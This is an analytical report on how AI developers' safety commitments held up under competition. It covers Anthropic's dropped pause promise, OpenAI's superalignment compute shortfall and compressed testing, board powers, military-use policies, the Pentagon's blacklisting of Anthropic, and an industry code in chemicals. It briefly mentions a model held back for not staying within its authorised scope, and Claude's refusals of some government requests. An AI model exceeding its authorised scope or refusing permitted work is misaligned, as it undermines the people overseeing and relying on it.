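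Karnofsky also thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks fit this description, and staff made progress on them. ASL-4 was so daunting that teams could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies with METR in 2023, and says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a central aim. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one.

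### People who took Anthropic at its word

Many people had formed that impression from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who thought the original policy's conditions for a pause were unclear, and quoted the commitment to him. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from this belief, whatever the policy's exact wording allowed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, says the company and its staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, dismiss critics, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation.

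Hubinger replies that he only claimed the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and never said Anthropic wouldn't change it. Anthropic did from the start reserve the right to revise its policy, but people couldn't tell from this that the company might remove the main promise when it became hard to keep. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

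Thomas also says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Yet in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published that May, Anthropic repeated its "public commitment not to train or deploy" without adequate safeguards. Outsiders relied on that promise for about a year while people inside Anthropic were considering whether to drop it. However, companies can't announce every proposal they discuss, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the changes only "very recently".

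Dropping the promise also removed a possible warning. Williams and Freund argue that a company giving up revenue to pause would have sent a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They argue that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies a launch would not have the same effect. Karnofsky expects that, in the current climate, a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He thinks this is especially likely if Anthropic stops when it can no longer show that a model is safe, long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. His objection applies most strongly to an automatic pause, and he accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances.

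Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worries that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. But he liked the emphasis on public risk reports.

Competitors may copy the weaker promise but not the new reporting. Williams and Freund are seriously concerned about this because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. It would do less harm where a rival had already weakened its own pause terms, as reviewers for the AI Safety Index believed Google DeepMind had.

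Mowshowitz also points out that the old escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had reached a dangerous threshold first, or was about to. The new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross one, even if its model greatly increases the total risk. He no longer thinks Anthropic should use the word "commitment" for anything in the policy, and prefers "intending". He credits the company for standing up to the Pentagon that same week, but trusts that kind of action more than promises about the future. He says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

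Even so, Mowshowitz thinks it was better to announce the change than to break the promise quietly just before a launch. Habryka also considers the old policy unworkable, but thinks people should hold Anthropic accountable for making the promise.

Williams and Freund judge the change more favourably. They reacted negatively at first, but came to think that the Risk Reports and Roadmap partly made up for the lost promise. As they see it, Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind; invoke its escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to play down the risk it was adding; or admit that it wouldn't keep the promise. They prefer the last. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so losing the promise matters less to them.

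Their approval depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how rivals respond. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it blames a problem no company can solve alone.

### Competition, drafting or learning

Anthropic and its staff don't fully agree on why the policy changed. Anthropic's text puts the collective action problem first, and Kaplan talks about competitors. Karnofsky says the main reason was to correct design flaws, and that the lack of regulation was not new. He doesn't regard the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

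Competition is probably the best explanation for the loss of the pause commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and withdrew the promise whose effect on its business depended most on rivals. But it was responding to pressure it expected later. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The case is therefore not an example of a company abandoning a pause that was already losing it customers.

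Poor drafting made the problem worse, because Anthropic promised to meet standards it hadn't defined, at thresholds it couldn't reliably measure. The claim that the highest security levels are infeasible is a less convincing reason to drop the pause, since a pause commitment is meant for exactly the case in which safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of protection in the time he expected without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. The safeguards were therefore infeasible largely because Anthropic couldn't build them without falling behind.

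Anthropic had found its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards useful, and the Risk Reports extend that practice. Anthropic also learned from experience that thresholds were harder to measure than expected. This difficulty is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on competitors.

Internal drafts and board papers from January 2025 onwards would most directly distinguish these explanations, because they would show whether staff were discussing failed tests or the prospect of falling behind competitors. Anthropic's future choices will also be evidence. If competition was the main cause, the company should accept a binding pause once its rivals are bound too, and its later support for a coordinated slowdown is consistent with that. If the main problem was how the promise was drafted, the company should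 be willing to make clearer unilateral promises that require little sacrifice. Williams and Freund suggest two such promises: a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

If Anthropic's revisions mainly reflect what it has learned, some should make the rules stricter, and the company shouldn't tend to raise thresholds just before its models reach them. Outsiders could check the timing by comparing the date of each revision with Anthropic's internal test results from the preceding weeks, if the company released them.

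## How launches, budgets and decision rights overrule charters inside companies

A company can keep its safety policy unchanged and still do less than it promised, through ordinary decisions about deadlines, budgets and who has the final say. Suppose a tester discovers eight days before a launch that a new model sometimes gives dangerous help, and needs two weeks to find out how serious the problem is. The outcome depends on what counts as evidence, who controls the schedule, and what each person involved stands to lose from a delay.

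### An objection before a launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at large technology companies. The interviewees dealt mainly with problems such as biased algorithms. The study largely predates the current race between frontier developers, but it describes in unusual detail how an objection moves through a company.

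Product teams were mostly friendly, and few people objected to ethics itself. But product managers controlled the time and money. They decided, for instance, whether a team could replace a flawed dataset, and they resisted recommendations that threatened the launch date. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A product's design was easy to change early on, but teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when fixing a problem meant scrambling or delaying the launch. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

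The objector also had to put the harm from a launch into numbers, because companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users. That harm was uncertain and hard to count. One intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by adding friction to make it safer. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Some workers avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product", but that argument is harder to make when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

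Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern had three bosses in three months.

The interviews suggest how the costs of a delay fall on different people:

| Person | Power over the launch | What a delay may cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics or safety worker | Can raise the problem and recommend a fix | Goodwill, promotion, perhaps the job |
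| Product manager | Controls the schedule and project budget | A missed date and weaker results on the team's targets |
| Vice-president | Can back the objection | A fight with colleagues, for little reward |
| Chief executive | Can postpone the launch or make safety a company target | Revenue and investors' confidence |

The person with the least power therefore takes a large personal risk by objecting. One interviewee had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, and pointed to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

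These accounts come mostly from people working in responsible AI. Only four interviewees worked outside it, and one of them, a director, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. Frustrated workers may have been more willing to talk, although those with the most to lose may have stayed silent.

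*The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports similar obstacles, based on interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using other software. Work to reduce risk competed with other product goals and was hard to prioritise when nobody clearly owned it. Nine developers ranked risks partly by what clients or the business cared about at the time. One prioritised leaks of personal data because clients always asked about them, while another put off addressing the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map".

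*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more routine, but staff often still lacked training and organisational support. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they can't show how often an objection delays a launch.

They also don't isolate the effect of competition, because a company without rivals would still have deadlines, targets and reorganisations. But executives who fear a rival have a reason to set an earlier deadline, and the tester may then see only a deadline that nobody is willing to move, not the competition behind it.

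### The 20% promised to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise could have kept safety research from having to compete for chips every quarter, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share through the normal quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The sources said Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the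 decisions.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn. But Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote under his own name when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The wording of the promise, the resignations and the end of the team are documented, but the refusals and the percentages rest on what insiders told journalists.

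The promise was also badly drafted. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most in the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of annual computing capacity by July 2023, the team could have expected 20 units a year under the most generous reading and 5 under the modest one. The promise covered only computing power secured by that date, so the team's share of total capacity would shrink as OpenAI grew. If capacity reached 500 units, 5 units would be 1% of the total.

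OpenAI could therefore argue that it hadn't missed a deadline when it disbanded the team, since more than three years remained. It could also count safety research done elsewhere in the company, because it had promised the computing power to an effort as well as a team. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. But a promise that OpenAI could keep by giving almost nothing for three years would have done little to help the researchers it was meant to support.

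Competition is a plausible reason for the shortage, because the chips that ran alignment experiments could also have trained or served products. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Company politics is another possible explanation. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and later lost his influence, and five sources told Kahn that the team's access to chips worsened after that. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start, so politics may not have been the only cause.

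Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack has a firmer claim on computing power than the Superalignment team had. The team had to win its chips in each budget round, whereas the monitoring is mandatory for the company's most capable training runs, as Constantin reported.

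A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to judge a reorganisation from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and split its work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim and included OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team.

Kahn also describes separation agreements that let OpenAI take back already-earned equity from former employees who criticised the company. Altman acknowledged the provision and promised to fix it. He said he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Such a clause can keep people quiet without being enforced, although nobody can measure how many stayed silent because of it.

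### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a major new model, compared with several months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. The sources also said that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released.

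OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become faster, but it denied that it was compromising on safety. It said automated tests had made its process more efficient, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it launched.

Four days after the report, OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework, which cited more frequent releases as a reason for relying on tests that "scale". A company can run automated tests on every version and compare the results, but they work best for dangers that someone has already thought of. The framework also provides for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert attacks on the model, but it doesn't require one before every launch. The Safety Advisory Group can request them when it wants more evidence.

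OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Testers working to a short deadline are likely to find fewer of these abilities. The model can then look less dangerous and stay below a threshold that would require more safeguards. OpenAI could follow every later step of the framework correctly and still release the model with too little protection.

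The report is among the more direct pieces of evidence that competition weakened a safety practice, because people close to the testing blamed competition for the change. But they were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published how many days it tested each model, which would help settle the matter.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 to prepare its leaders and board for safety decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The same person makes the final decision on a launch and is responsible for funding the safety work. Leaders can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster". Its recommendations should be as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

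A group like this can still have influence because it puts objections in writing and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so there is a record if the chief executive ignores a warning. But it can't delay a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2025) says it announced in May 2024, provides oversight, and the framework lets the board reverse a decision. To help the tester with eight days left, the committee would have to learn of the objection and act before the launch.

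Google DeepMind gives its reviewers more authority on paper. Its February 2025 framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability threshold only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework named internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google as examples of such bodies, but it did not specify whether a more senior executive could overrule a refusal.

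Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have had the main say over deployment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic described publicly in 2023, works through the board instead. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed their power to elect directors to grow in stages until they could elect a majority of the board. Directors chosen by the trustees should find it easier to accept a costly delay than directors chosen by investors.

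Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better suited to replacing reckless leaders than to stopping a particular launch, since changing a board takes much longer than releasing a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic has defended as a safeguard in an experimental arrangement. The Trust was in place when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but this doesn't show that the Trust failed, because the trustees may have agreed with the decision.

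OpenAI's board had the formal power to fire Altman, but its decision to do so in November 2023 did not last. Kahn recounts that the staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and several of the directors who had removed him stepped down. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, so the episode did not test its power to stop a dangerous launch. But it does show that competition for staff, like competition from a rival product, can weaken a board's authority. Microsoft had offered jobs to employees who wanted to follow Altman out, which left the directors with the prospect of governing an almost empty company.

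### The charter, the profit cap and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI tried early on to limit the pressure to compete. In its 2018 charter, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would mean very low enmity between teams, because OpenAI would no longer see a careful rival's success as a defeat.

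The clause included no procedure for applying it. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. It has never publicly invoked the clause. This doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI can say that no rival has met the conditions. But a company that believes it is ahead of its rivals, or more responsible than they are, will rarely conclude that one of them has met those conditions.

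When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap was meant to share the proceeds of an enormous success. It did much less to relieve everyday commercial pressure, because an investor whose stake had grown fivefold still had reason to want it to grow tenfold.

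OpenAI attributed its decision to drop the profit cap partly to competition. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many strong AGI companies. OpenAI also argued that it needed vast amounts of capital and that investors wanted conventional shares.

OpenAI had also considered ending the nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the restructuring it completed that October, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

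The restructuring strengthened the safety rules in some respects. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation and gained explicit authority to halt a release, even one within the company's own risk thresholds. Investors could now earn unlimited returns, but OpenAI could not drop its commitments to the attorneys general simply by editing a policy document.

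Who holds these powers may matter as much as the powers themselves. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the committee, also sat on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards have to disregard the company's finances when they discuss safety, then consider them again for other business.

OpenAI has since stopped some of its own work, including two weeks of training in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, although it was less prone than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to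 the company, so it is unclear whether the committee played any part.

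## Military use: bans withdrawn and a refusal tested

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened rules that had kept their AI out of military work. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits on how the US Defense Department could use its models, and the department designated the company a national security risk.

### What replaced the bans

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reason given |
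|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No weapons development and no military use | No developing weapons or harming people, but no general ban on military use | Clearer rules, and room for national-security work that fits its mission |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military or espionage use of its Llama models | Same ban, with an exception for US agencies and contractors, and for close allies | Supporting American security and keeping American open models ahead of China's |
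| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition for AI leadership, in which democracies should lead |

OpenAI still banned weapons, but an army could now use its models for logistics without breaking the rules. Meta's exception depends on who the user is, which is hard to enforce because anyone can download Llama. Google gave up the most, because it dropped the list of banned uses it had published in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. An employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer point to that list and, under the new text, would have to argue that Google's oversight was inadequate, which is much harder to show.

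Google and Meta both cited rivalry between countries rather than between companies. None of the three companies gave revenue as a reason. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it is hard to tell how much the prospect of such contracts influenced the earlier changes.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's case. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack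 without a person approving each target.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services.

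Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

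On 24 February, the day Anthropic's weaker policy on pausing took effect, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its affiliates. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

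Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. He formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

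### A supplier ready to step in

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes and defined the limits largely by existing law and department policy. Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information later published.

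A company's refusal has less effect when the customer can take the same job to a rival. Suppose four companies could do the job equally well and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing. If one refuses, the chance that the other three also refuse is 12.5%. Once any of them publicly accepts, that chance is zero. The company that refused has then lost the contract, and the use it objected to may go ahead anyway. If it refused because current models are too unreliable, a rival's equally unreliable model is just as dangerous.

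Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how competition strengthens a customer's position. The department could press Anthropic so hard partly because Anthropic had competitors. If all the leading developers had refused together, the department would have faced a much harder choice, so each company's willingness to hold out may depend on what it expects the others to do.

The department could not replace Claude immediately. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, and a government lawyer later said the department planned to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Other agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April. A company with an unusually good product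 can therefore refuse a customer at less risk than one whose product is easy to replace.

The department also made refusal cost Anthropic far more than a lost sale. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that all the government measures together would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. Anthropic had an interest in showing the court that the damage was serious, but there was some evidence of harm beyond its estimates. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's action.

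### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, D.C., 25 September |
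|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
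| Result | The designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The ban on Claude in Defense Department work stands |

Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its only analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that the company had no access to its models after deployment. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

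The appeals court accepted a version of this argument. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Katsas also found it reasonable for the department to worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

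The two courts also viewed Claude's earlier refusals of some government users' requests differently. The appeals court counted them against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical analysis of the ruling, points out that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Lin described one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. She found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

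A limit that exists only in a contract is a stated commitment. A supplier could make it operational by training the model to respect it, but under the appeals ruling, training a model to refuse can make its developer a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

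### Who should set the limits

The department argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses lawful tools, because voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. If each supplier added its own restrictions, commanders would have to keep track of several companies' rules during a war. Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but even one such call could take too long in combat.

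In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepted that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

Amodei agreed that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only the right to decline to sell Claude for two purposes. His argument about reliability depends on knowledge the developer is well placed to have, and it should weaken as models improve. His objection to mass surveillance would become more pressing, because better models could let the government learn more about Americans by combining information on a huge scale. Congress could settle the surveillance question by updating the law. Until it does,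 "all lawful uses" leaves the department to interpret old laws for new technology, often in secret.

The democratic argument gives the department a strong reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish the one that refused. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the appeals hearing, arguing that the government could simply decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs.

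### What a supplier can see

Even if the department had accepted both limits, Anthropic would have struggled to tell whether it was following them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or change a model once it is running on military systems. The government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores. Its usage policy for military customers was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce. If the department had broken that promise, Anthropic would probably have learned about it from a contractor, a leak or a news report.

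A dispute over one overseas operation shows how little an outsider can establish. Anthropic put media reports into the court record that identified it as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to the conservative website RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The two sides disagree about what happened next:

- Michael says that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software company that supports the department. He counted this as a sign that Anthropic couldn't be trusted.
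- Amodei says that Anthropic has "never raised objections to particular military operations". It is undisputed that he told the department, before it acted against the company, that he had no objection to this one.
- The appeals court treated the episode as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use. Lin found that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else.

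None of this shows what Claude did in the operation, or whether its use came close to either of Anthropic's limits. A supplier may also be penalized for asking such questions, since Michael cited the executive's remark as a reason for the designation.

OpenAI said it would have more control under its own agreement because it would run its models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep security-cleared staff involved. That should reveal more than a contract clause alone, but the public still has to trust the company and the department. The public also has to trust the military's own assurances. During the conflict with Iran, Fox News reported that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and had said that humans made the final decisions. Outsiders had no way to check how much time those people had or how closely they examined the software's recommendations.

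### What the refusal changed

Anthropic's refusal doesn't seem to have stopped the department from getting a contract for all lawful uses, since OpenAI's agreement allowed them. But the refusal probably affected the contract's wording, because few people would otherwise have checked it for a limit on domestic surveillance. Within days of announcing the agreement, and after heavy public criticism, OpenAI added language that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording may still be weaker than Anthropic's limit, because an agency could collect Americans' data in bulk while pursuing a foreign target and call the collection unintentional.

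The refusal also drew outside support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The employees backed Anthropic even though their own companies stood to gain from its exclusion. Their support may matter commercially, since developers compete for researchers as well as contracts.

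The case shows that a company can keep a costly commitment under severe pressure, although Anthropic had already agreed to give up most of its other restrictions. Holding out may have been easier for Anthropic because it had a large commercial business outside government, and because giving in would have damaged its reputation with staff and customers who had chosen it for its stance on safety. A smaller company that relied on defence contracts might not have survived the same measures.

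Other suppliers may be less willing to refuse now that they have seen the consequences. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting from the appeals ruling, thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her on the choice contractors now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

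## Responsibility pledges in other industries

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how much a company can lose by refusing what a rival is ready to accept. Companies in other industries have tried to share the burden of restraint through joint pledges, and some of these pledges are old enough that researchers have measured their results.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the whole chemical industry, because the public didn't distinguish between careful and careless companies. In 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

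King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe an industry association's code with over 100 management practices and no limits on pollution. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and a plan to use less office paper could count as reducing waste. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

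King and Lenox could test the code because US factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987. They used ten years of reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

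Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. So were firms that polluted more than comparable firms. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had more to learn from other members and needed more protection. After an accident, a member could cite the code as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

This selection effect is the opposite of the one Wang and colleagues suspected among the White House signatories, where the first companies to sign were probably already doing much of what they promised. A demanding code with outside checks should attract careful firms, but careless firms may benefit most from an undemanding code that improves their image.

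Comparing members with non-members can mislead when either clean or dirty firms are more likely to join a code. Suppose a code has no effect, and clean firms emit 60 tonnes a year while dirty ones emit 100. Members will emit 40% less than non-members if only the clean firms join, and 67% more if only the dirty firms join.

King and Lenox therefore also compared how fast firms improved. Members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their peers. After the code began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report a large reduction that the code did not cause.

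When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect on relative improvement, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that the code sped up members' improvement, but weaker reason to think that it slowed their improvement.

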